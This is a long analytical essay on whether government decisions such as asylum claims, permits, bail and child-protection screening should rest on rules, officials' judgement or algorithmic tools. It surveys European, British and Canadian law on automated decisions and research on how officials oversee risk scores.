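Officials can also agree with each other and be wrong. In Britain, 42 per cent of a sample of asylum decisions from the year to May 2025 had "significant or fail errors", according to the National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025). The Home Office was still trialling AI summaries at the time, so people working without them made most of these errors.

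The auditors put much of the blame on haste. The Home Office had relaxed its recruitment to clear a backlog, and some of the people it hired were ill-suited to complex decisions. Managers thought a new caseworker needed about seven months to become fully effective, but almost 35 per cent of caseworkers left in 2024-25. The department has since tightened recruitment, and retention has improved.

A decision can contain an error and still give the applicant the right answer, so appeal results are a useful second check. ECRE, an alliance of European refugee organisations, reports that judges decided 14,117 asylum appeals in Britain in 2025 and allowed 39.5 per cent of them, although most appellants could not find a legal aid lawyer. Many other appeals ended because the Home Office withdrew its refusal. These figures do not give an error rate for all refusals. People with stronger cases may be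 more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because conditions in the appellant's home country changed during the wait.

ECRE also cites a report in which the United Nations refugee agency traced many of the faults to the interviews, where interviewers failed to clear up inconsistencies or establish key facts. This weakens the argument from individual justice, because a human interviewer is supposed to ask the applicant to explain puzzling details. But software would not necessarily decide better, since a program that read the transcript of a bad interview would be missing the same facts.

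### Whether a rule is easier to correct

Critics of discretion also argue that a society can correct a bad rule more easily than a bad habit of judgement. Anyone can read a published rule before an agency applies it, and researchers can test it on old cases. A court can strike it down for everybody at once, and a minister can change it in a day. A judge's habits can be detected only after she has decided many cases, and statisticians may then argue about them for twenty years. Some habits are never detected, because nobody keeps the necessary records. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues could not compare members of the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges' decisions, because the Justice Department kept no figures on how each member decided.

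That Board also shows how discretion can hide a change of policy. In 2002 the attorney general, John Ashcroft, removed five members whom the previous administration had appointed and encouraged others to leave. He also had single members decide most cases, with little or no written explanation. He did not change the definition of a refugee, but the share of asylum appeals that the Board decided in the applicant's favour fell from 37 per cent in fiscal year 2001 to 13 per cent the next year and 11 per cent by 2005. The appeals may have become weaker, and the researchers do not claim to know which rate was fairer.

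The argument for rules depends on someone in power reading the rule and wanting to correct it. Robodebt shows that this may not happen. Its averaging rule was easy to understand, but the government used it for years despite its own lawyers' warning. A bad rule also harms everyone it covers, not just the people on one harsh caseworker's list.

A scoring tool that learns from data may be impossible to read the way one reads a rule. Auditors can still run it twice on the same file, changing only the applicant's nationality, to see whether the score changes. They cannot do this with a judge, who would remember the first hearing. Being able to test software this way is an advantage, provided the agency allows it.

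### Is an unjust rule better if everyone gets it?

Defenders of discretion have a strong reply to *Refugee Roulette*, which is that consistent decisions can still be unjust. The Miami judges would have been perfectly consistent if they had refused every Colombian. Auerbach and Sobel accept the general point, writing that comparing officials with their colleagues cannot reveal a fault they all share, such as a prejudice. When the rule is unjust, an official who decides differently from colleagues may be the only one who does the right thing.

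An official who makes exceptions to an unjust rule helps only the people whose files reach her. The others remain under the rule, and her exceptions may make it look milder than it is. Consistency therefore has some value even when it does not produce justice. A large unexplained difference between officials' decisions shows that something besides the applicant's case is affecting the result, although it does not show which official is right.

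Ramji-Nogales and colleagues similarly rejected quotas for asylum grants, because an office's average may not be the correct rate and conditions in the countries people flee can change quickly. They also doubted that more detailed rules would help, since they had no evidence that disagreement about the law had caused the differences between adjudicators. They recommended more careful hiring, more training and stronger appeals. They also wanted the most and least generous adjudicators to talk to each other and, if that failed, to hear cases together.

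Canada's refugee board had already tried something like this in the late 1990s. If two regions' grant rates for the same nationality differed by more than 30 percentage points, the board checked whether its information about the country was up to date and encouraged its members to discuss the difference. *Refugee Roulette* does not prove that such measures work. Taylor's response to it, *Refugee Roulette in an administrative law context*, points to the "unhappy history" of attempts to reform American disability decisions, where adjudicators had also differed widely.

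### Can individual attention survive the caseload?

Critics of discretion have an equally strong reply to the argument from individual justice: governments rarely pay for it. In the Danish municipality that Petersen and colleagues studied, a three-year trial programme cut each social worker's caseload from 35 to between 15 and 20. The programme's designers thought earlier and closer work with families would solve problems before they grew. Extending the programme to everyone would take about twice as many social workers.

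The Home Office, by contrast, has gradually stopped having one caseworker take a claim from start to finish, according to the National Audit Office. Separate teams with productivity targets now handle each step. This may be efficient, but an official who sees only one step has less chance to notice that a detail from the interview explains an odd document.

A fair comparison judges an agency's actual officials against a tool's actual performance, rather than its supplier's claims. An agency that cannot examine every question closely should focus on those that most need it. For example, a clear rule can settle whether someone has paid a fee, and officials could use the time saved to judge whether that person is telling the truth.

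### Facts, standards and values in one asylum claim

Most sensitive decisions involve questions of fact, questions about applying an open standard, and choices between values. Separating these helps show which ones need a person. Suppose a bus driver asks for asylum in the United States. He says the police in his home city beat him after he drove protesters to a demonstration, and that they will do it again if he returns. He also says he has no interest in politics and only took the job for the money.

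Whether there was a demonstration that day is a question of fact, and a tool could be very useful in answering it. It could search news reports in the local language, check the dates and find accounts of what the police did to other drivers. An official could then open the reports and see whether the tool was right.

Whether the driver is telling the truth is also a question of fact, but a tool can't settle it in the same way. Past files show which applicants the officers believed, but the government seldom learns which applicants were honest. A tool trained on those files would therefore learn to imitate the officers, including those who believed almost nobody. It could still flag a conflict between two of the driver's dates. A person should then ask him about it and listen to the answer, since people can confuse dates for many reasons.

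The officer must next apply an open standard. American law protects people whose race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group is at least one central reason for their persecution. She has to decide whether a beating counts as persecution, and whether police who mistake a paid driver for an opponent are persecuting him for a political opinion. A tool could find earlier decisions about similar mistakes, or warn her that her colleagues usually decide such cases differently. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues note that persecution has never had a definitive definition, because people's understanding of it keeps changing. A tool could not settle the matter by counting earlier decisions, since the next unusual case may be a reason to change that understanding again.

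Even if everyone agreed about the danger, someone would still have to decide how much danger is enough to qualify for protection. If a perfect tool put the driver's chance of persecution at 20 per cent, he could qualify for asylum, since the Supreme Court has suggested that a 10 per cent chance may make a fear "well-founded". He would not qualify for withholding of removal, a more limited protection that requires a chance of more than 50 per cent. The two thresholds reflect different judgements about how much risk the country may impose on a person by sending him back. Legislators and courts, not the tool or the officer, should set them in public, and the officer should apply them.

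These questions are not always easy to separate. When the tool searches for police violence against drivers, someone has already decided that the driver's job matters. If it had searched only for violence against political activists, it might have found nothing, and the officer might have treated that as an answer about the facts.

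## When does the law count a decision as made by a person?

Suppose a cook applies to extend his residence permit after three years at the same restaurant. A program rates the risk that the job is a sham at eight out of ten. An officer opens the file, sees the score, and clicks "confirm refusal" thirty seconds later. She had the power to grant the extension, and her name goes on the letter.

Lawyers in different countries can disagree about whether a person made a decision when an algorithmic tool was involved. Legislators and courts have tried four ways of keeping people involved: restricting decisions in which nobody takes a meaningful part, requiring a person to re-examine a computer's adverse findings, reserving open-ended judgements for officials, and requiring suppliers to build tools that people can supervise.

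### Limits on solely automated decisions

The best-known limit is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. Its Article 22, *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, the person has explicitly consented, or a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. A public agency will usually need such a law, because someone applying for a permit is not making a contract and can hardly refuse consent.

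In 2018 guidelines, which do not bind courts, Europe's data protection regulators tried to stop agencies from avoiding this limit merely by putting an official at the end of the process. The official's involvement should be more than a token gesture, so the official should have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. The officer in the cook's case had the authority but did not look at the data.

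The EU's Court of Justice took a different approach in *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA would not explain how it weighted the data, and argued that it only supplied information and the bank decided. The Court held that the score itself was an automated decision, because the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer's loan application.

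The judges worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the applicant an explanation, and the bank could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. Their solution was that the score itself can count as the decision. When it does, the loan officer acts too late to make the decision less automated, and her conduct matters only as evidence of how much the score influenced her.

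A 2023 article on Verfassungsblog, a website on constitutional law, noted that it was not clear that a score could be a decision, and that the Court relied on the German court's description of what banks did. The ruling therefore leaves open how often officials must follow a score before it becomes the decision. In *Effects of the Schufa judgement on AI applications* (2023), the Hamburg data protection authority predicted that the ruling would have consequences far beyond credit scoring.

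Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, applied SCHUFA to a public agency two weeks later. The Public Employment Service had built a program called AMAS to estimate jobseekers' chances of finding work. It sorted people into groups with high, medium and low chances, using data such as age group, sex, health and caring duties, but not motivation, debts or housing. According to the trade news site PPC Land, people in the low group could not get expensive specialist training. Advisers had to discuss the result with each jobseeker and had the final say.

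The Austrian data protection authority banned the program in August 2020, before its use was due to become compulsory. It accepted that internal guidelines left the decision to advisers, but argued that nobody outside could check whether advisers followed them. It also feared that shorter interviews would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely. The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban that December, holding that Article 22 covered only decisions made without any human intervention.

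The Verwaltungsgerichtshof's *Ro 2021/04/0010-11* (2023) overturned that judgment. The court held that the program's output could be an automated decision even though an adviser had the final say. Training and guidelines might show that advisers did not rely exclusively on the program, but its output could still decide the matter. This extended SCHUFA to a case in which the same agency both calculated the score and acted on it, as many agencies do. But the judges did not rule that AMAS had broken the law. They sent the case back because the lower court had not established what else advisers considered, or how much weight they gave it.

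In September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again found for the employment service. PPC Land reports that the court relied on the compulsory interviews, the advisers' training, and their power, and even duty, to depart from the score in individual cases. The program could not overwrite an adviser's correction, and offices monitored corrections so they could step in if advisers routinely accepted its results. These safeguards are much more substantial than a confirm button. The court found no sign that advisers would treat the score as decisive despite their instructions, but it had little behaviour to examine because the system had never gone beyond a pilot.

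Austria's Public Employment Service (AMS) had deleted everything in autumn 2020, before the court ruled on its algorithm, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, and its head said he would not revive the tool. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) nonetheless describes the ruling as supporting the tool's "continued use".

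In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) limited what a person can claim from the mere existence of a score. A mail-order company had looked up a man's credit score in 2019, and he asked the credit agency to explain the logic behind it. The court held that he had a right to this explanation only if the score had decisively influenced a concrete decision about him, not if it merely might have. The cook can point to a refusal, but an applicant whose file a program put in a slow queue may have more trouble identifying a decision, even though the delay could cost him his job.

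### Britain's test of meaningful involvement

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but Parliament replaced Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The new articles took effect on 5 February 2026, and EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*, an online copy of the legislation, lists the old Article 22 as repealed. Under Article 22A of the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

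This test puts more weight on the officer's own work than SCHUFA does, but the statute does not define how much work is enough. The Information Commissioner's guidance on AI, written for the old law, is more specific. Under that guidance, reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider factors it leaves out, and have the authority and competence to reject it. If both Houses of Parliament approve, a minister may also make regulations declaring what does or does not count as meaningful involvement. Such regulations could resolve the uncertainty, but they could also make very cursory review lawful.

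Britain has changed the rules on when solely automated decisions are allowed more than it has changed the definition of one. Under the EU's rule, such a decision is unlawful unless an exception applies. In Britain, an agency may now generally make one if it tells the person affected and lets them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. An official therefore often becomes involved only after a refusal, and only if the applicant asks.

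A stricter rule still applies to decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health, religion, ethnic origin or political opinions. A solely automated decision requires either the person's explicit consent to the use of the data, or both a substantial public interest and a basis in law or a contract. Most asylum claims involve such data, since they are often based on persecution for religion or politics, while a visitor's bank statements may not. Parliament has therefore protected human judgement more firmly in asylum than in ordinary visa work, although the rule doesn't mention either.

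The EU may change its version too. The European Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR in November 2025, but Austria's data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025), which had banned AMAS, expected negotiations to take at least two to three years.

### Re-examination of adverse matches

European judges have required more of the human reviewer when computers screen airline passengers. Airlines give governments booking data such as itineraries, contact details and payment information. Programs compare the data with police databases and with criteria meant to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals, and produce a "hit" when a passenger matches.

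In Opinion 1/15 (2017), on the planned passenger data agreement with Canada, the Court of Justice required a person to re-examine each hit because automated analysis so often goes wrong. The EU's 2016 directive on passenger data contains a similar duty, and the Court explained what that duty involves in *Ligue des droits humains* (2022).

A reviewer must check whether the program's hit concerns someone who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime. Governments must give reviewers clear and objective criteria for this check and ensure that reviewers apply them consistently and without discrimination. Reviewers must keep records so that others can check their work. If a reviewer disagrees with the program, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

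The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the screening criteria without human intervention. It reasoned in part that such systems can be so opaque that nobody can tell why they produced a particular hit, and a reviewer who does not know the reason for a hit cannot properly check it. The Dutch civil servants who reviewed childcare-benefit claims had this problem.

The judgment cites figures from 2018 and 2019 showing that, on human review, at least five out of six people flagged by automated processing were false positives. The reviewers were evidently not just confirming the automated results. The figures do not show how many of the remaining people were also wrongly flagged, or whom the programs missed. Human review would not uncover missed suspects anyway, since the duty to review applies only to people who have been flagged.

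These rules apply now, but only to passenger data. A residence-permit office could copy them, though neither judgment obliges it to.

### Discretion that statutes reserve for people

Germany and Finland also limit automation according to the kind of question an agency has to answer. Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act allows software to issue an administrative act entirely by itself only if a legal provision permits it and the agency has neither *Ermessen* nor *Beurteilungsspielraum*. *Ermessen* is freedom to choose the legal consequence once the facts are established, for example when an office "may" extend a permit. *Beurteilungsspielraum* is a margin of judgement in deciding whether a condition is met, and courts review that judgement only to a limited extent.

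Both terms are narrower than discretion in the everyday sense, and even a very hard question may involve neither. Someone must weigh evidence to decide whether the cook's job is a sham, but a German court can normally review the answer in full, so the office has no protected margin. If the statute also says that the office *must* extend the permit of anyone with a genuine job, section 35a would let a legislature authorise software to refuse the cook's extension. Another provision of the same Act gives him some protection by requiring an agency that uses automatic devices to consider relevant facts he provides that the automatic procedure would not pick up.

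Section 35a is also an ordinary statute, so a later and more specific law can depart from it. Tax and social-benefit offices already follow separate rules. The section mainly makes a legislature think before it allows automation, which is useful but weaker than a constitutional guarantee.

Finland added its general rule on automated decisions, section 53e of the Administrative Procedure Act, in 2023. An authority may decide a matter automatically if it has judged in advance that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed whatever does. The automatic part must follow processing rules that people have drawn up in advance from the applicable law, which rules out a model that works out its own criteria from past cases. The authority must also give the person a free way to demand a correction, unless the decision simply grants what they asked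 for, and software may not decide that demand.

The Finnish rule gives better protection against the problem with the cook's file, because it depends on whether the matter needs individual consideration, not on how strictly a court would review the answer. It also allows a sensible division of labour, in which an official can judge whether the job is genuine and software can then calculate the permit's dates and issue it. The rule's weakness is that the authority itself decides in advance which matters need individual consideration.

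### Duties to build tools that people can supervise

The EU's AI Act of 2024 mostly regulates tools and the organisations that supply and use them. It classes certain uses as high-risk. In migration, these include assessing the risks a traveller or migrant poses and helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including the reliability of evidence. The list also includes polygraphs and some systems for identifying people. The Act exempts some listed tools that do only a narrow or preparatory task, but never one that profiles people. The exemption might therefore cover a tool that summarises the cook's file, but not one that scores him.

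Article 14 requires suppliers to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse it, and interrupt the system. Article 26 requires the agency using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

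Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that officers be able to oversee the system. A screen with a clear explanation and an easy override button can satisfy it even if officers rarely use them. An agency that gave its officers thirty seconds per case might breach its duty to support them, but the Act sets no minimum time, and Article 14 does not invalidate a hasty decision.

Article 14(5) is firmer, requiring at least two competent people to verify a result separately before anyone acts on it. It covers only remote biometric identification, such as a camera system matching a passer-by's face to a database. EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to arrest or removal. Two officials would not necessarily have protected the cook, since both could have looked only at the score.

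None of this binds the cook's permit office yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the Act's listed high-risk uses, including migration, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It postponed the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Agencies may have longer for older systems, because the Act as adopted in 2024 gave authorities until August 2030 to make existing high-risk systems comply, and until the end of 2030 for parts of the EU's large migration and border databases.

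The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025. One forbids using only profiling or personality traits to predict that a person will commit a crime. Article 22 of the GDPR and the passenger-data rulings also apply now, so European agencies are still not free to automate refusals, despite the Omnibus.

### Canada's scale of impact

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, links the human role to how badly a decision could affect someone. It covers systems that only assist an officer as well as those that decide alone. Before using a system, a federal department must complete a questionnaire, and the answers place the system on one of four levels. Level I is for slight, brief effects, level II for moderate effects that are probably reversible, level III for serious effects that are hard to reverse, and level IV for very serious, irreversible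 effects.

At levels I and II, the system may decide without direct human involvement. At levels III and IV, people must intervene at specified points, and a person must make the final decision. The scale matches a common intuition that a parking permit and an asylum claim need different treatment. However, the department answers the questionnaire about its own system, and the Directive is government policy rather than a statute.

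It does not explain how thoroughly the person must consider the final decision. The Canadian immigration department's rule that its tools may not refuse anyone does not explain this either, since it covers only who issues the refusal.

### The thirty-second refusal

Under Article 22, the cook's lawyer would first find out what usually happens to applicants who score eight. If officers refuse nearly all of them, the SCHUFA ruling supports treating the score itself as the decision, even though an officer makes the final click. The office would then need a law that authorises such decisions and contains safeguards. The office would probably respond, as the Austrian employment service did, by pointing to its training manual and its officers' power to depart from the score. This defence should be weaker if its computer records show that officers routinely refuse applications in thirty seconds.

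In Britain the lawyer would have a good argument that the officer's involvement was not meaningful. But even if the lawyer won that argument, the refusal might still be lawful. If the file contained no specially protected data, the cook would be entitled to information, a chance to respond and reconsideration by a person. That could be enough, provided he learns of these rights in time and the next officer reads the file.

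The passenger-data standard would give the clearest answer if it applied to permits. The officer's confirmation would not count as a review, because she had no objective criteria, checked no evidence and recorded no reason for agreeing.

In Germany her click might take the refusal outside section 35a, because the software did not issue it entirely by itself. The cook would then have to rely on an older principle. If the law gave the office a choice, German courts can set aside a refusal in which the officer never exercised it, a fault close to what English-speaking lawyers call fettering. If the law left her no choice, he would have to argue that the office had failed to investigate the facts. In Finland the condition is easier to use against the office. Whether the job was real required individual consideration, so an official had to assess that question, by doing more than looking at an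 eight, before software could issue the refusal.

From December 2027, the AI Act would give the cook's lawyer a reason to examine the screen, the officer's training and her workload. The supplier might have met all its duties even though the officer ignored every warning. In Canada, the result would depend on the level the department gave the tool using the questionnaire. At level II, nobody would have to take part in the decision. At level III, a person would have to make the final decision, and the department could say that a person had made it.

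The differences become clearer if the officer does her job well. Suppose she spends twenty minutes on the file, phones the restaurant, finds that nobody there has heard of the cook, and refuses him. Her involvement is clearly meaningful under the British test, and she has assessed the question that Finnish law leaves to her. But the office may still refuse nearly everyone who scores eight, and its statistics would not show whether officers obey the score or check carefully and usually find it right. Under SCHUFA, a court would therefore have to find out how much the score influenced her, and the best evidence would be what she looked at before agreeing with it.

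## Do officials advised by a tool still judge for themselves, and with what results?

When lawmakers require a person to take part in a decision, they expect that person, such as the officer who had the cook's file, to notice when a score is wrong and do something about it. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared this expectation with research on how people actually use algorithmic tools and concluded that it was mostly wrong.

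Green collected 41 documents, including laws, bills, official guidance and manuals, on how people should oversee algorithms in the public sector. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. These counts are a better guide to which ideas are in use than to how common each one is, because the sample is not random. Ten of the 14 documents about discretion concern the Allegheny child-protection tool or risk scores in American criminal justice, two subjects Green picked because they were controversial.

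Green's first claim about these policies is that people cannot do the oversight the policies ask of them. An agency can get around a restriction on solely automated decisions by having a person sign them. Discretion does not help if officials override the tool in the wrong cases. Guidance often treats understanding the tool and weighing other evidence as part of meaningful involvement, but both are hard to do. Green cites experiments in which explanations led people to trust incorrect recommendations, and research in which training failed to eliminate automation bias.

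Green's second claim is that requiring oversight makes faulty tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion and saw a list of concerns about the tool. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it changes no sentences, because it can improve sentencing only by changing some. He also thinks that oversight rules shift blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, their chief blamed a "horrible investigation", although he admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time.

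These cases show people using human oversight to defend a tool, but not that the court or the police would have given up the tool without a human overseer to point to. The charge of false comfort also depends on whether people are as bad at oversight as Green believes, because if officials did catch most errors, the comfort would be justified. The point about blame does not depend on this, as a chief can blame his detectives however good they are.

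### Deference in experiments and interviews

Researchers have mostly looked for automation bias. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants judged teachers with the help of a prediction of each teacher's performance, which conflicted with other evidence in the file. Some participants learned that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others learned that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, with 605 people, the algorithm's prediction did not influence participants more than the expert's.

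The second experiment, with 904 people, gave the same result but also found selective adherence, which means following advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. Participants followed a poor prediction from either an algorithm or an expert more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The third experiment tested 1,345 civil servants and found neither bias. It took place shortly after the childcare-benefits scandal, which the researchers suggest had made civil servants alert to discrimination. That explanation is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result and had no comparable group from before the scandal.

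The experiments give good evidence that people do not defer more to software than to a human expert, but weaker evidence about whether people think for themselves when anyone advises them. They test for automation bias by comparing responses to an algorithm with responses to an expert, so someone who obeyed every adviser would show none.

Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just Like I Thought*, compared advice that officials expected with advice they did not. In spring 2021, 124 Dutch police officers read up to three invented scenarios (a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing) and chose between two places to cut off the fleeing offender. A mock AI system recommended one of the two. The researchers knew from earlier interviews which place officers would normally favour. For example, officers had said that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by fast car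 along a motorway.

Officers rated the trustworthiness of advice that matched their professional judgement at about 5.3 out of 7, and advice that did not match it at about 4.9. Giving some officers a short explanation, such as that robbers often flee by motorway, made no statistically significant difference to their trust. Officers were somewhat more likely to follow advice they trusted more.

Selten and colleagues infer that frontline officials can, to some extent, correct a faulty system, because they weigh its advice against what they know. Their experiment cannot establish this because the scenarios had no right answer. An officer who rejected the advice might have been correcting an error or making one. The researchers interpret officers' distrust of advice that contradicts their judgment as confirmation bias, but an officer with twenty years' experience may be right to distrust it.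 They also draw two worrying conclusions that seem sound. Officers are unlikely to correct a tool whose errors match their own prejudices, and a fair and accurate tool may fail to change a prejudiced officer's mind.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested the first of these worries more directly. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025) reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from either a system that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system's advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Public officials might have different priorities, but they would also find discrimination hard to detect,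 because it is a pattern across many files and each recommendation may look reasonable on its own.

Snow's *From satisficing to artificing* (2021) reports interviews with 13 practitioners in British and American children's services about three tools. One tool raised warning flags according to fixed rules, another gave a risk score, and the third wrote a two-page brief on a family. Nine practitioners described combining the tool's advice with their own judgement, five ignoring it and one deferring to it, with some giving more than one of these answers. But five of the 13 were not using their tool, so they could only say what they expected to do.

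Interviews may also miss deference, since people do not always notice it in themselves. The practitioner whom Snow classed as deferring first said that the number of flags would not guide her decision. Snow then described a child whom the practitioner had met and had no concerns about, but to whom the tool had given five flags. The practitioner answered that she would investigate at once, because "There's something going on for that child." Snow thinks this may have been caution rather than real trust in the tool. None of the practitioners described dropping their own concern because a score was low, which would be the more dangerous kind of deference.

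Combining a tool's advice with one's own judgement is not necessarily good either. Seven of the nine practitioners who did so showed signs of bias when Snow gave them invented cases. In one case, the tool rated a boy as low risk, but the office had wrongly closed an almost identical case the week before. Several practitioners said this would make them more cautious. Snow calls this recall bias, but a tool that has just missed one abused child may well miss a similar one, and she admits that the caution could be a reasonable response to new evidence.

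The practitioners who ignored their tools judged independently, but they had often misunderstood the tools they were rejecting. Some thought the software could not take account of written case notes, when it did.

Officials' accounts of what they do can differ greatly from the records. In Poland, records show that job-centre staff changed fewer than one in a hundred of the profiles that software gave to jobseekers.

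A tool can also change an official's judgement without her deferring to it. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public made simulated decisions about bail or sentences. Those who saw a risk score gave more weight to risk and less to other considerations. A judge who disagrees with a score might still spend the hearing deciding whether the defendant is really an eight out of ten, and hardly think about what will happen to his job if she jails him.

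### Whether officials notice a wrong score

The most encouraging evidence for oversight comes from a technical fault that made Allegheny County's tool display some wrong scores after it was introduced. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) worked out the correct scores and compared them with call screeners' decisions. Screeners were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed when the county introduced the tool, so they were not simply ignoring it.

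The screeners could spot a strange score because they had heard the allegation and could look up much of the family's history themselves. However, the study counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the program would have shown without the fault. The result is good evidence that people can catch a malfunction, but it does not show that they would catch the mistakes a tool makes when it works as designed.

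Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, examined four years of decisions in the same county. They calculated that if the tool had decided alone, the share of Black children investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With screeners deciding, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they looked at the whole situation and allowed for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

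The difference is impressive, but the comparison is with a policy the county never adopted. A smaller gap also does not prove that screeners made better decisions. They may have narrowed it by sparing families pointless investigations or by closing cases in which a child was in danger, and the disparity figures alone do not show which.

Police officers in London did much worse with facial recognition. According to research that Green cites, they judged the computer's matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. An officer usually has two pictures and no other knowledge of the person, so he has little to check the computer's answer against.

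Some of the most careful studies concern bail, where an American judge decides whether a defendant may go home before trial and on what conditions. A risk tool predicts whether the defendant will miss court or be arrested again. Judges often depart from these tools. Green reports evidence from several jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release people, which increased the number of people detained.

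Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied Kentucky, where a 2011 law made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate scores. Judges could override the default, and did so more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores. The judges may have known things about these defendants that the data did not record. Still, discretion widened a racial gap in Kentucky, whereas Cheng and colleagues found that it narrowed one in Allegheny County.

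Albright's result does not show whether the overrides were mistakes. That is hard to measure because a court learns whether a defendant will behave only if the judge releases him. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) addressed this problem by studying judges who received cases more or less at random. Some judges released the kind of defendant whom others detained, so the economists could estimate how the detained defendants would have behaved.

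In one study, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges chose which recommendations to override no better than chance. The other 10 per cent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm did not have, and to react less strongly to dramatic events.

Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which the judge saw a risk assessment in a randomly chosen share of almost 1,900 cases. Seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, returned to the trial and found that the assessment had not made decisions about cash bail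 more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the assessment or a large language model would have made them less accurate.

The bail studies cast doubt on the general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms. Most judges in one court system would have done better by not overriding the tool, but a minority improved on it. In Wisconsin, the human decisions were better than the software's. Green makes a strong case that agencies should not assume oversight will be good, but a weaker case that it never will be.

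### Why frequent overrides do not show good judgement

Regulators and agencies often treat overrides as a good sign, but even frequent overrides can make decisions worse. Green notes that under European and British guidance, a decision may count as solely automated if officials agree with the tool too routinely. Managers of risk tools also cite overrides as evidence that staff still think for themselves. Both are right that an official who can never disagree with a tool is not exercising judgment.

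Suppose an agency must grant or refuse 1,000 applications, and everyone can later agree on which answer was right. Its tool gives the wrong recommendation in 100 cases, so it is 90 per cent accurate. Officials correct 60 of those errors but also overturn 90 of the 900 sound recommendations. The agency now makes 130 errors, 40 that officials missed and 90 that they added, so its accuracy falls to 87 per cent.

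These officials appear careful. They caught most of the tool's mistakes and accepted nine out of ten of its good recommendations. They overrode it in 150 cases, or 15 per cent, which a regulator might take as evidence of independent judgment. But good recommendations were nine times as common as mistakes, so by rejecting even a tenth of them the officials introduced more errors (90) than they corrected (60). If they had overridden only the 60 mistakes they caught, their override rate would have been 6 per cent and their accuracy 96 per cent.

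To put the condition generally, let *e* be the share of all cases in which the tool is wrong, *c* the share of those errors that officials correct, and *s* the share of sound recommendations that they overturn. Overrides improve accuracy only if

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *s*

In the example, the left side is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 and the right side is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The condition means that more than half of overrides must be right, but here 60 out of 150 were.

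The same officials would improve accuracy if their tool were worse. If it were wrong in 200 cases, they would correct 120 errors and wrongly override 80 of the 800 sound recommendations, raising accuracy from 80 to 84 per cent. If it were wrong in only 10 cases, they would correct six errors, so their overrides would raise accuracy only if they wrongly overrode no more than five of the 990 sound recommendations. An agency that improves its tool may therefore find that its officials' overrides start to lower accuracy, even though the officials have not changed.

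Accuracy may not be the right measure, because it counts every error equally. If the 60 errors that officials corrected would have sent refugees back to danger, and the 90 new ones gave protection to people who didn't need it, many of us would prefer the officials' result. We would then compare the total harm that overrides prevent with the total harm they cause. The formula also works only for a choice between two answers. With three or more, an official can rightly reject a recommendation and still choose another wrong answer.

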